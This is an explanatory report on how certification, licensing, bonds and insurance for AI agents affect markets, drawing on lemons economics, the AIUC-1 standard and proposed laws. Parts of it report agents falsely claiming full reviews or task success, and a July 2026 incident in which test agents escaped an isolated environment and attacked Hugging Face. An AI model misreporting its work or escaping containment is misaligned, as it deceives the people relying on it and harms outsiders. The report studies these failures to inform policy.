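# When Assurance Costs on AI Agents Help or Hurt the Markets They Serve

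## What assurance for AI agents is and what it costs

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone, such as buying, booking, writing code or moving money, with little supervision. Assurance is anything that gives buyers or third parties grounds to rely on an agent, such as a test, a certificate, a licence, a bond or an insurance policy. All of these cost money, which sometimes pays for itself because people buy agents they would otherwise have been afraid to buy. In other cases, the cost only makes agents more expensive, or keeps small suppliers and poorer users out of the market.

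### Why an agent's quality is hard to see

Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and required each to have four properties. An agent had to work with minimal oversight, pursue a broad goal by breaking it into steps, change things in the world through software tools, and handle vague instructions across a range of tasks. The ability to change things matters most to a buyer, because an agent can do harm directly, while a chatbot's bad answer usually does harm only once a person acts on it.

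Buyers learn little from inspecting an agent. Developers train agents to pursue objectives, but Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that the training methods leave it unclear which objectives the finished system has picked up. The supplier's test results would be the next best evidence, but most suppliers do not publish them. Of the 30 agents in the index, 25 had no published internal safety results and 23 had no published information about testing by outsiders. Staufer and colleagues counted only what was public at the end of 2025, so some of those companies may test in private, but buyers cannot tell which ones do.

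Most published scores are averages, so they don't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. A buyer can work around an agent that always fails on the same tenth of its tasks much more easily than one that fails on a random tenth, yet both score 90%. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* by running each task five times. If an agent succeeds on a task in a share p of its runs, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². This is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, 0 for one that succeeds half the time, and 0.64 for one that succeeds nine times in ten. Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, accuracy rose a great deal, but the overall reliability score, which also covers robustness to rewording and the accuracy of an agent's stated confidence, rose only a little.

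Buyers of most products at least find out afterwards whether they got what they paid for, but this is less certain with agents, because the buyer often learns what the agent did from the agent's own report. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files, for example to decide whether a payments service was ready to ship. In 67.9% of runs the agent did not open every file, even though reading a single line counted as opening it. Of the reports on those incomplete reviews, 80.4% either claimed a full review or did not mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed deliberately planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened everything. To catch this, a user would have to redo the review they were paying the agent to do.

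Passing tests do not prove that an agent has finished its work, either. In one case in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), two relevant tests passed and an agent changing a database reported that all tasks were complete, but its code skipped the required indexes whenever a table's key already spanned several columns. A missing index usually slows a database down without breaking it, so the customer might not notice for months.

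Economists call a service a credence good if the buyer cannot judge its quality even after receiving it. Some agent work fits this description, but some, such as booking a flight, does not. The important factor seems to be whether anything other than the agent can check the work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that customer-service agents falsely reported success at a rate of 3% in settings where an independent process could verify their actions and 44 to 52% in settings where none could.

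### Five instruments

Five assurance instruments recur in proposals for AI agents. They differ in what they require of a supplier and when the supplier has to pay.

| Instrument | What it demands | May suppliers sell without it? | When the money is spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | An entry for the agent or its provider in an official list, with or without a test of quality | No, where the law requires it | At entry and at any renewal |
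| Certification | A third party's statement that the agent met a published standard | Yes, unless a law says otherwise | Before the certificate, then at each retest |
| Licence | Permission for the agent or its provider to serve the market | No | Before the first sale |
| Bond | Money put up in advance, which the supplier forfeits if the agent causes a defined harm | Yes, unless a law says otherwise | Locked up from the start, lost only after harm |
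| Insurance | A contract in which an underwriter takes on a defined risk of loss for a premium | Yes, unless a law says otherwise | In premiums, for as long as the cover lasts |

Registration, certification and licensing have long been used to regulate occupations, but the terms are applied inconsistently. NGA's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022), a guide from the US National Governors Association, gives the example of the "certified nurse aide", who cannot work in a nursing home without the certificate and so really holds a licence. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, likewise treats compulsory certification of AI before release as a form of licensing. The useful distinction between schemes is therefore whether an agent without the credential may still be sold. A licence usually enforces a minimum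 quality standard, a level of quality below which selling is forbidden.

Registration alone may reveal nothing about quality. In the occupations that use it, a worker gives the state a name, an address and a list of services, but no proof of training. For AI agents, registration would give an injured party somebody to sue. Hadfield and Koh discuss tying every agent that enters into contracts to an identified person or firm that is responsible for what the agent does. They also discuss making the agent itself a legal person, with assets that a court can seize.

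People often mention bonds and insurance in one breath, but they work differently. Ross (2017), in *The Inverted Pyramid*, describes the usual kind of bond, in which a surety company investigates a business, vouches for it, and pays the customer if something goes wrong. The surety typically refuses to issue a bond if it expects a claim. An insurer expects some claims as a matter of course and sets its premiums to cover them. After an accident, the bonded business loses its collateral and the insured one faces a higher premium. (Ross wrote for the Institute for Justice, which campaigns against occupational licensing, so his enthusiasm for both needs some discounting. The distinction holds up anyway.)

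A legislature can combine instruments. According to the Institute for Justice's *Alternatives to Licensing*, Alaska and Washington generally require building contractors to register, post a bond and carry insurance, whereas most states require a licence.

### Four kinds of cost

Assurance cost means everything a supplier spends to obtain assurance, and the invoice from the certifier may be the smaller part of it.

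One-off fees are the simplest kind: the application, the first audit, the staff time to assemble the documents.

Agents also need more repeated testing than most products do. One of the two benchmarks that Rabanser and colleagues used has 165 tasks, so a single accuracy figure takes 165 runs, and running each task five times takes 825. Testing how the agent copes with reworded instructions or deliberate tool failures adds more. Rabanser and colleagues also recommend testing again over time, because databases and software interfaces change. Model updates are another reason to retest. Nearly all the agents in the agent index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and most of their suppliers do not make those models. When the developer updates a model, a supplier may end up selling an agent that differs from the one it tested.

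A supplier that posts a bond gets the money back if its agent does no harm, so the cost is having that capital locked up in the meantime. A supplier that could earn 8% elsewhere gives up 8,000 a year on a bond of 100,000, and one that has to borrow the money may pay much more.

Requiring approval also delays an agent's release. Until the agent is approved, its supplier earns nothing from it and customers can't use it. The International Center for Law & Economics, in a comment that NTIA cites, argued that if new code needs permission, a correction to a product already in use might need it too, leaving the faulty version in service while the supplier waits.

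Most of these costs do not grow with sales. Agents, like other software, cost almost nothing to copy (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025, *The Coasean Singularity?*), so a supplier can spread the cost of one round of testing over every copy it sells. A bill of 150,000 comes to 15 per sale for a supplier with 10,000 sales and 150 per sale for one with 1,000.

### Lemons

The standard argument for paying for assurance comes from the economist George Akerlof. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses the example of used cars. "Lemon" is American slang for a bad car. An owner knows whether the car is a lemon but a buyer does not, so good and bad cars must sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who keep them. The average car on sale is then worse, so buyers offer less and more owners decide not to sell.

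In Akerlof's example, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times that. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car should change hands. But at any price p up to 2, only owners of cars worth less than p will sell. The average quality on offer is therefore p/2, which is worth three quarters of p to a buyer. Nobody will pay p for that, so no car sells at any price. This is adverse selection, in which hidden quality tends to drive good sellers out. It also occurs in insurance, where a higher premium drives away healthy customers and leaves the insurer with sick ones.

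In a simple example, a good agent is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 70 to supply, while a bad one is worth 20 and costs 10. Half of all agents are good. If buyers could tell them apart, each good agent sold would create a gain of 30 and each bad one a gain of 10, so selling one of each would create a gain of 40.

Buyers who cannot tell good agents from bad ones will pay at most 60, the average value. Supplying a good agent costs 70, so the good agents leave the market. Buyers work this out, the price falls to 20 or below, and only bad agents sell. The gain per pair falls by 30, to 10, even though nobody has been cheated. Akerlof counted lost honest trade of this kind among the main costs of dishonesty.

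Now let a certifier offer an accurate certificate at 15 per sale. A good agent with a certificate costs 85 to supply and is worth 100, so its supplier comes back, and any price in between leaves both sides better off. Bad agents cannot get the certificate and go on selling for up to 20. The gain per pair is 15 from the good agent plus 10 from the bad one, or 25. At a cost above 30 the certificate would push the good agent's cost past 100, so no supplier would ever buy it, and the market would stay at 10. (A ban on uncertified agents would change these sums, and so would harm to people outside the sale.)

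The result depends on the share of good agents in the market to begin with. Once more than five agents in eight are good, the average value passes 70 and good agents stay in the market without any certificate. Suppose eight in ten are good and suppliers charge the most that buyers will pay, which is now 84. All ten agents sell, for a total gain of 260. If the same certificate is then offered, a good supplier can charge 100, pay 15 and keep 85, which is 1 more than before, so every good supplier buys one. The same ten agents sell, but the suppliers have spent 120 on certificates, so the total gain drops to 140 even though the certificate is accurate, voluntary and fairly cheap.

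*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people behave like the buyers in the story. It gave 330 people a series of 30 judgments, such as spotting fake hotel reviews. They could make each judgment themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. With no information about the systems, people learned surprisingly little. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were three in the pool and underestimated it when there were six or nine.

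Other participants saw an accuracy label. By design, a third of the lemons carried a good one. The label added about 36 coins per task, out of a possible 300, when there were three lemons and about 24 when there were six. It made no clear difference with nine lemons, which makes sense because three of the four systems with a good label were then lemons. Prices were fixed throughout, so the experiment is evidence about how buyers choose but not about whether good suppliers would leave.

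### Where the four positions part

There are four main positions on what to require of agents. Supporters of voluntary certification want independent bodies to test agents but would let buyers choose untested ones. Supporters of prior approval want an authority to license an agent or its provider before the agent can act, at least where the stakes are high. Supporters of bonds, capital requirements and insurance want suppliers to have money at risk before any harm happens, so that victims get paid and suppliers take care. Supporters of liability and reputation would require nothing in advance and rely on lawsuits, reviews and lost customers to deal with bad agents.

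They part on five questions, and the worked example has a convenient assumption in place of an answer to each.

1. Who pays for assurance? In the example any split of the cost between supplier and buyer gives the same total gain.
2. Do compulsory standards raise quality, or only prices? The example has a fixed stock of good and bad agents, and no supplier ever improves one.
3. Can new and small suppliers still enter? Every supplier in the example pays 15 per sale, however few sales it makes.
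4. Can users with little money still buy? Every buyer in the example can afford to pay 100 for a good agent.
5. Can buyers believe a voluntary certificate? The one in the example is never wrong.

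## The case for voluntary certification

Supporters of voluntary certification point out that some buyers have more to lose from a bad agent than others. A bank that lets an agent issue refunds can lose a lot of money, while a student who wants a reading list loses ten minutes. If certification is optional, the bank can insist on a certified agent and pay extra for it, suppliers whose agents can pass will get them certified, and the student can keep using a cheap, untested one. Nobody has to decide how much testing is enough for the whole market. A supplier that thinks the test isn't worth the money can skip it and see whether customers still buy.

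The certificate in the earlier worked example brought good agents back into the market only because bad agents could not get one. Real tests are sometimes wrong, so supporters of voluntary certification need a reason to expect that bad suppliers won't get certificates too.

### When a certificate separates good from bad

The economist Michael Spence worked out the general condition in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), using education as his example. A degree can identify able workers even if it teaches them nothing, as long as less able workers find it too costly to get. For a certificate to identify good suppliers, passing must cost bad suppliers more than it earns them, and good suppliers less than it earns them.

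The example shows how demanding this is. A bad agent costs 10 to supply and sells for 20, a profit of 10. With a certificate, its supplier could charge 100 and make 90, so the supplier will try to get one unless passing the test costs more than 80 per sale. The certifier charges every supplier a fee of 15, which won't deter bad suppliers, so they will be kept out only if they fail the test.

Suppose a supplier can retake the test without limit, at a cost of 15 per sale for each attempt. An agent that passes a share q of its attempts needs 1/q attempts on average, for a total cost of 15/q. A good agent that passes 90% of the time therefore costs about 17 to certify. To deter suppliers of bad agents, the total must exceed 80, so bad agents must pass less than about 19% of the time. A test they pass 25% of the time is too easy, because certification then costs their suppliers only 60. Enough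 of those suppliers would buy certificates to push the price of certified agents below what good suppliers need to cover their costs.

Testing more often screens out more bad agents, but it also rejects more good ones. If a supplier's agent had to pass four tests in a row to keep its certificate, and the results were independent, an agent that passed half its tests would keep the certificate one time in sixteen. The good agent with the 90% pass rate would keep it only about two times in three.

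A bad supplier can also pass by improving its agent, which supporters see as one of the main benefits. A good agent costs 60 more to supply than a bad one. A supplier that upgraded at that cost would make 15 per sale with the certificate, compared with 10 without it. But tuning the agent to the test would be even more profitable if it cost less than 60.

### Why silence should count against a supplier

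A second argument is that buyers could learn a lot even about suppliers that publish nothing. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) each showed that buyers should treat a supplier's silence as bad news.

Suppose every agent has a quality score from 1 to 10, all scores are equally common, and suppliers can publish their score for free but cannot lie about it. If all suppliers stay silent, buyers assume the average, 5.5, so every supplier with a score of 6 or more would do better by publishing. The remaining scores then average 3, so suppliers with a 4 or a 5 publish as well. That lowers the average to 2, so suppliers with a 3 publish, and then those with a 2. Only suppliers with a score of 1 have nothing to gain by publishing, and buyers can infer their score from their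 silence, so buyers learn every score without a law requiring disclosure.

A certifier matters here because it makes the "cannot lie" assumption more realistic. The other assumptions are harder to satisfy.

Publishing a quality score usually costs money. Suppose each point of quality is worth 8 to a buyer and a certificate showing the score costs 15 per sale. A supplier with a 5 still buys one, but a supplier with a 4 does not. If everyone from 1 to 4 stays silent, buyers assume 2.5, so certifying a 4 would add only 1.5 points, worth 12. Buyers then cannot tell a 4 from a 1. A certificate that shows only a pass has a similar effect at the top, because an agent that barely passed looks the same as an excellent one.

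Buyers also have to know that the supplier has a score to hide. A small company that never tested its agent has no results to publish, and if many companies are in that position, a supplier with bad results can pass as untested.

Finally, buyers have to notice when a seller stays silent and draw the right conclusion. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in the laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). As the theory predicts, players with good information revealed it and those with bad information often did not, but the receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. They did better with feedback after each round. A company's purchasing department, which sees many suppliers and has a checklist, probably behaves more as the theory predicts than somebody choosing an agent on a phone.

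The market for AI agents offers some evidence of its own, since most of the widely used agents in the agent index had no published safety results. If buyers had punished silence the way the theory says, those agents would not be widely used, or their suppliers would have published. (Some large customers may see results privately, which would make the market a bit less blind than it looks.)

### How AIUC-1 works

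The best-developed certificate for agents is AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched in 2025. The July 2026 version has 51 requirements in six areas and is attached to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board.

| Area | Requirements | An example | Requirements for outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|
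| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another | 0 |
| Security | 10 | Detect attempts to manipulate the agent with hostile text | 1 |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful or off-topic answers | 3 |
| Reliability | 4 | Stop the agent from using software tools it has no authority to use | 2 |
| Accountability | 15 | Name a person responsible for each kind of change to the system | 0 |
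| Society | 2 | Put up guardrails against use in cyberattacks | 0 |

Six of the 51 requirements say that outsiders must test the agent at least every three months. The tests cover attacks, harmful answers, off-topic answers, made-up answers, misuse of tools, and any other risks specific to the agent. The other 45 requirements concern safeguards, policies and records, which an auditor checks using evidence from the supplier.

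AIUC gives the example of an agent that might pay an unauthorised refund. The supplier would have to show that the agent can use only approved tools, that its transactions have limits, and that the system records each tool use. An outside tester would then try to get the agent to exceed its authority. Human approval of sensitive actions is a supplementary control, so a supplier can pass without it.

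No AIUC-1 requirement specifies how often an agent must complete its work. A buyer learns something about whether a certified refund agent will pay the wrong person, but not whether it will settle 95% of claims or 60%. AIUC-1 therefore addresses the part of the lemons problem that concerns dangerous agents, but largely omits useless ones.

To get certified, a supplier chooses an auditor that AIUC has accredited. The auditor examines the safeguards and paperwork, while AIUC runs the technical tests itself and issues the certificate. AIUC also has a stake in selling insurance for the agents it certifies, and this conflict of interest affects whether buyers should trust the certificate.

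Limebear explains in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust* that the process begins with a search for gaps, which the supplier fixes before the tests start. Limebear works for ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate. Fixing gaps first improves quality if the fixes are real. It also means that a supplier willing to keep fixing should eventually pass, so how well the certificate separates good suppliers from bad ones depends on how much the fixes cost. The share of applicants that give up would be informative, but readers can't learn it from holders' announcements, since companies that give up don't announce it.

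A certificate lasts 12 months, with a full audit each year and technical tests each quarter. Three months is a long time between tests for a product whose underlying model may change overnight. AIUC itself lists a new model version, new instructions and new tools among the changes that should prompt the company using the agent to assess it again. Between outside tests, the standard relies on the supplier to decide which changes need approval and to test those changes itself.

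Suppliers also choose what to submit for certification. Fin, which sells a certified customer-service agent, notes in its guide *AIUC-1 Certification* that a certificate usually covers particular products, not the whole company. It advises buyers to ask for the full report instead of relying on the badge. This advice also helps with the disclosure problem, because the report contains test results that can distinguish a comfortable pass from a narrow one.

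### What a certificate costs and what comes with it

BSI, the British standards body, offers the audit of policies and controls but lists no fee on its web page, *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, and invites companies to get in touch. Fin puts the time involved at roughly 4 to 10 weeks, depending on how many safeguards the supplier already has. The supplier then pays for quarterly testing for as long as it wants to keep the certificate.

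The amount of testing varies a lot. ElevenLabs's agents went through 5,835 technical tests, according to Limebear, while the accounting firm KPMG (2026) reported a little over 900 for an internal platform. These totals don't measure how hard the tests were, but they suggest that the cost of testing depends heavily on what an agent does.

Suppliers can avoid some of the cost by building on a platform that is already certified. Limebear writes that companies using ElevenLabs's platform start with up to 75% of the requirements met. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property website, certified its voice agent in four weeks and needed less than two hours of engineering time to set up the tests. ElevenLabs has a strong incentive to pick its easiest case, but the mechanism is plausible because one company pays for the shared safeguards and its customers only have to cover what they add.

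Accounts differ on whether certification includes insurance. Stan (2026) reported in *Lovable’s answer to enterprise AI risk is an insurance policy from Lloyd’s* that customers of a certified agent are covered through Lloyd's of London against the failures that the standard is meant to prevent. Drata (2026), which sells compliance software, describes the insurance as optional and puts the maximum at $50 million. A buyer relying on the cover should therefore ask to see the policy.

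### Signs of demand

AIUC-1 has spread quickly among companies that sell to other companies. In February 2026 Schellman (2026) became its first accredited auditor and described a consortium of more than 60 corporate security leaders behind the standard. By August KPMG put the number at more than 250. Coalfire (2026) announced provisional accreditation as an auditor in May, and Sensiba (2026) announced full accreditation in November.

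Holders of the AIUC-1 certificate include Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, and Cursor, which makes a coding agent. Several other companies have announced that they were the first of their kind to be certified: ElevenLabs in voice AI, Fieldguide (2026) in audit and advisory software, and KPMG among the four biggest accounting firms. Bramwell (2026) reported in November, in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, that BlackLine had announced the same for what it calls agentic financial operations. A company would announce that it was first only if it thought customers would care. Being first also implies that the company's direct competitors were still selling without the certificate.

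Lovable, whose product lets people build software by describing what they want, got its certificate in August 2026. The announcement was aimed at corporate purchasing teams, which can block a product that employees already want to use. Stan reports that 80% of the people who build with Lovable are not technical, and these users seem like the ideal audience for a certificate because they cannot inspect the code. The focus on purchasing teams still fits the case for voluntary certification well, because it means the buyers with the most to lose are the ones asking for certificates. The announcement does not show that purchasing teams then approved Lovable more often, or that anybody paid more for it.

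The accountants' entry may matter more in the long run. In October 2026 the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, announced a joint certification with AIUC. The partners describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, a report on how a company protects the data it holds, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The AICPA governs SOC 2, accountants do the work, and many corporate buyers ask for it although no general law requires it.

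SOC 2 is voluntary but has become close to a condition of doing business, and the AICPA presumably hopes its new offering will do the same. According to the Journal of Accountancy, that offering was still in a pilot in the autumn of 2026, with a full launch expected in early 2027. So far it is evidence only that accountants want to sell assurance for agents, though the pilot might help show whether buyers want it enough to cover its cost.

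Most of the evidence of demand comes from companies that sell certificates, audits or certified products. The security specialist Lenny Zeltser wrote one of the few independent assessments, *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. He writes that a supplier's clearest reason to get the certificate would be that buyers are asking for it, and he expects several cycles of scrutiny before anyone knows what it is worth. Figures on lost sales, price differences or insurance claims would make that clear sooner.

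### Certificates with a legal reward

Even a perfectly accurate voluntary certificate has a gap. Buyers pay for protection against harm to themselves, and have much less reason to pay for protection against outside harm, meaning harm to people who are neither buyer nor seller. If an agent breaks into a stranger's computer while doing its job, the stranger had no say in whether it was certified. AIUC-1 has only two requirements under "Society", and a supplier can meet either one by implementing guardrails or documenting them. (Some of the others protect outsiders too, such as the limits on what an agent may do with its tools.)

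Governments could close the gap by adding a reward of their own. One source of this idea is *Regulatory Markets* (2023) by Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the work on agent economies discussed above, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. In their scheme, a government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate for a certain kind of accident. It then licenses private regulators that show they can achieve those outcomes. AI companies must hire one of these regulators but can choose which.

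Hadfield and Clark think that private regulators would have the money and the motive to develop better and cheaper tests than a government agency could. Companies might choose the most lenient regulator, which the government is supposed to prevent by checking outcomes and withdrawing the licences of regulators that miss their targets. This works only if the government can measure those outcomes. It could easily count failed payments, but the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened would be harder to measure, because lax and strict regulators would have the same perfect record until one occurred.

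In a regulatory market, an AI company must buy oversight from a licensed private body. Proposals for independent verification organisations keep the licensed bodies but make certification voluntary. Companies may still sell without it, but those that get certified receive some protection from liability if their systems later cause harm.

That protection could vary greatly in strength. Immunity would end a lawsuit over a covered harm. A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care is weaker, because the court would assume the company was careful unless the injured person proved otherwise. Supporters argue that companies badly need a way to know in advance what a court will regard as careful, and that either protection would give them one. Critics answer that people who never agreed to the bargain would bear more of the losses, and that a certified company would have less reason to exceed the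 standard.

Legal protection also makes it harder to separate good agents from bad ones. Suppose expected legal claims are 2 per sale for a good agent and 8 for a bad one, and certification halves both. The good supplier saves 1 per sale and the bad one saves 4, so in the earlier example the bad supplier's gain from a certificate would rise from 80 to 84. Because the protection is worth most to the suppliers that do the most harm, a test that was just strict enough without it would become too lenient.

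California's SB 813 was the first prominent attempt to put voluntary certification into law. State senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in February 2025. Under the original version, the state's attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications, and certified developers would get some protection in lawsuits over personal injury and property damage. The bill did not pass in 2025. The two-year legislative session ended in 2026, and a bill that had not passed by then would have to be reintroduced.

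Some states have enacted weaker versions of the bargain. Since 2018 Ohio has given businesses a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme follows a recognised framework. In 2025 Texas passed an AI law that offers a defence, in cases brought by the state's attorney general, to companies that substantially comply with the risk management framework published by NIST, the US standards agency. Neither law requires a certificate. A company claims the defence after something has gone wrong and must then show that it was following the framework. This costs less up front than certification but gives buyers nothing to check before they choose.

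## The case for requiring approval before an agent may act

Supporters of prior approval want an authority to check an agent before it can do any damage, whether or not its customers ask for a check. Their model is the way most countries license surgeons and pilots. A patient can't hire an unlicensed surgeon at a discount, even if the patient fully understands the risk.

Hadfield and Koh write that a digital version of occupational licensing may be necessary for an efficient market, with specialised training for agents that work in law, finance or the management of critical infrastructure. Governments might also set minimum standards for how developers train and test agents, or confine agents to approved platforms where somebody can monitor them. Hadfield and Koh present these ideas as open questions for economists, including whether public or private bodies should do the licensing and whether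 some agents are too dangerous to allow into the market.

Supporters of requiring approval argue mainly that agents are unpredictable. Contracts and lawsuits work best when people can foresee what might go wrong, and few legal systems hold people liable for something they could neither foresee nor prevent. If a user tells an agent to make a million dollars, and it does something that neither the user nor the developer expected, a court may struggle to find anyone at fault. Examining the agent before it acts avoids this problem because it doesn't require finding anyone at fault.

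Copying makes this worse because thousands of copies of an agent can make the same mistake on the same afternoon, while a bad human adviser makes mistakes with one client at a time. Hadfield and Koh give the example of the "flash crash" of 2010, in which about $1 trillion of share value disappeared in 15 minutes and automated trading probably deepened the fall. A regulator that waited for a complaint would have been too late to prevent the fall, although prices mostly recovered the same day.

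The analogy with occupations is loose, though. A surgeon who qualified last year is much the same surgeon today, while an agent may be running on a different model by next month, so a licence would have to cover either one version of the agent or the supplier's procedures for changing it. A general-purpose agent that books flights can also draft a will, so a licensing authority would have to examine it for the most demanding work it might do or make sure that it refuses work it wasn't examined for. Examiners would have a big advantage over a medical board because they can test an agent on thousands of trial cases without hurting anyone, and the result applies to every identical copy.

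Unpredictability is a good reason to test agents before they act, but the less predictable an agent is, the less the test reveals about what it will do afterwards.

Registration is the more modest form of the proposal. Hadfield and Koh point out that legal identity is an invention. The Qin dynasty in China imposed surnames to tax and conscript people, and companies today have to register with a state before they can sue or defend themselves in its courts. Agents have no equivalent yet. A licensing authority would need a register of agents, because it can't withdraw permission from one it can't identify.

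### Leland's minimum quality standard

The economic theory of licensing starts with Hayne Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979), which added to Akerlof's market a law against selling below a certain quality. The better sellers in Leland's model have better opportunities elsewhere, so they need a higher price to stay. A minimum standard removes the worst sellers, so average quality rises and buyers will pay more. The higher price attracts some better sellers, who raise the average again.

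Akerlof's used-car market illustrates this. Quality ran evenly from 0 to 2, buyers valued each car at one and a half times what its owner did, and no cars sold. Suppose the law bans cars with a quality below L. At a price p, owners of cars between L and p will sell, so the average quality on offer is (L + p)/2, which is worth ¾(L + p) to a buyer. Buyers will pay no more than that, so p = ¾(L + p), which gives p = 3L. If L is 0.5, the price is 1.5 and every car between 0.5 and 1.5 sells. Once L reaches two thirds, the price is 2 and every legal car sells.

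| Minimum quality | Cars that sell | Price | Share of the possible gain from trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | No sales | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.75 | 13% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 to 1.50 | 1.50 | 50% |
| 0.67 | 0.67 to 2 | 2.00 | 89% |
| 1.00 | 1 to 2 | 2.25 | 75% |
| 1.50 | 1.50 to 2 | 2.63 | 44% |

Banning the worst third of cars restores nearly the whole market, even though buyers still can't tell good cars from bad ones. Any stricter ban only does harm, because it removes cars that would have sold anyway. These figures exclude the cost of inspecting the cars, which would reduce the gain from even the best ban and might eliminate it.

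In Leland's general version, buyers differ in what they will pay, so the price also depends on how many sellers are left. He found that a standard is more likely to help when buyers care a lot about quality, they keep buying as the price rises, better quality costs sellers little extra, and a low-quality service is worth little. An agent that files tax returns probably meets the first and last conditions, since a wrong return can be worse than none. An agent that recommends restaurants doesn't, because even mediocre recommendations are of some use.

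Leland also thought that a profession setting its own standard would be more likely to set it too high than too low. A stricter standard raises the price, partly because the average seller is better and partly because there are fewer sellers. The increase due to scarcity only moves money from buyers to sellers, but the sellers count it as a gain.

The car market gives sellers a reason to push the standard too high even without scarcity. Suppose the standard is at its best level, two thirds, and everyone selling a car votes on whether to raise it to 1. The three quarters of sellers whose cars are better than 1 would each get 2.25 instead of 2, so the increase passes easily, and the total gain from trade falls by about a sixth. Suppliers whose agents already pass would have the same interest in a stricter standard for agents, and they are also the companies most likely to have staff available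 for the committee that writes it.

### What a ban adds to a certificate

Leland compares a ban with a market in which buyers know only the average quality, but a voluntary certificate could achieve the same result as the ban. If a reliable inspector certified every car above two thirds, certified cars would sell for 2 and the others would not sell.

In the worked example with agents, the ban does worse than the certificate. Of the gain of 25 per pair under voluntary certification, 10 came from the bad agent, which some buyers were happy to get cheaply. A ban on uncertified agents removes the 10 and leaves 15. (The economist Carl Shapiro later showed that licensing tends to favour buyers who value quality highly over those who would rather pay less.)

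So a ban needs another justification, and the obvious one is harm to people outside the sale. Let h be the average amount of this harm per bad agent sold. The table applies the earlier numbers to ten agents, first with five good ones and then with eight.

| Rule | Total gain if five in ten are good | Total gain if eight in ten are good |
|---|---|---|
| No assurance | 50 − 5h | 260 − 2h |
| Voluntary certificates | 125 − 5h | 140 − 2h |
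| Ban on uncertified agents | 75 | 120 |

The ban does better than voluntary certification if h, the harm each bad agent does to outsiders, is more than 10, whichever column applies. That is because when a bad agent disappears, its buyer and supplier lose a combined gain of 10. If finding and stopping each illegal agent costs 3, h has to exceed 13.

The threshold is very different if nobody uses certificates. When half the agents are good, the ban beats an unassured market even if h is zero, because it brings good agents back, which is Leland's result again. When eight in ten are good, the market already works, and a ban makes every good supplier pay 15 per sale to get rid of two bad agents. The ban is then worthwhile only if the harm from each bad agent exceeds 70. A legislator who wants to license agents therefore needs to know how many are already good, as well as how much damage the bad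 ones do.

The case for a ban is also stronger when buyers are careless. If buyers ignore certificates, a good supplier earns nothing by getting one, and the market with five good agents in ten stays at a gain of 50. A ban raises the gain to 75 because buyers no longer have to check for certificates themselves. People in the laboratory experiments described earlier were not suspicious enough of sellers who stayed silent, so this case is plausible, at least for consumers.

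An average harm of 10 per agent can also come from very rare events. If one bad agent in 50,000 causes strangers a loss of a million, the average harm is 20, and the ban does more good than harm even though the other 49,999 agents never hurt anybody. If the rate is one in 500,000, the average is 2 and the ban does more harm than good. A regulator will find it hard to tell these rates apart before an accident happens, so either side of the licensing debate can pick a rate in that range that isn't obviously wrong.

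An incident in July 2026 showed how outside harm can happen. Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models, announced that a swarm of AI agents had broken into part of its systems. Five days later, OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes a follow-up investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had carried out the attack. Hugging Face had not chosen to deal with these agents, and no customer had bought them, so nobody was in a position to insist on a certificate.

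The incident also raises problems for licensing. OpenAI was still testing the models, so a rule requiring approval before sale would not yet have applied. Examining agents one at a time might also have missed what several hundred would do together, and Hadfield and Koh warn that interactions among many agents may be hard to predict for a long time. A licensing scheme that covered this case would have to regulate how companies run their tests.

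### The AI AGENT Act

On the day of OpenAI's announcement, US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT (Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer) Act, S. 5051. Three weeks earlier, he had published a discussion draft, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), which explains how the scheme would work. Davis Wright Tremaine's analysis of S. 5051 describes the same main parts.

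The bill is mostly about competition. Online platforms with more than 50 million US customers would have to let users send agents of their choice to shop, post or change settings for them, through an interface the platform maintains. Platforms could not favour their own agents. Warner's office argues in *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) that this would let start-ups compete on equal terms with the biggest technology companies.

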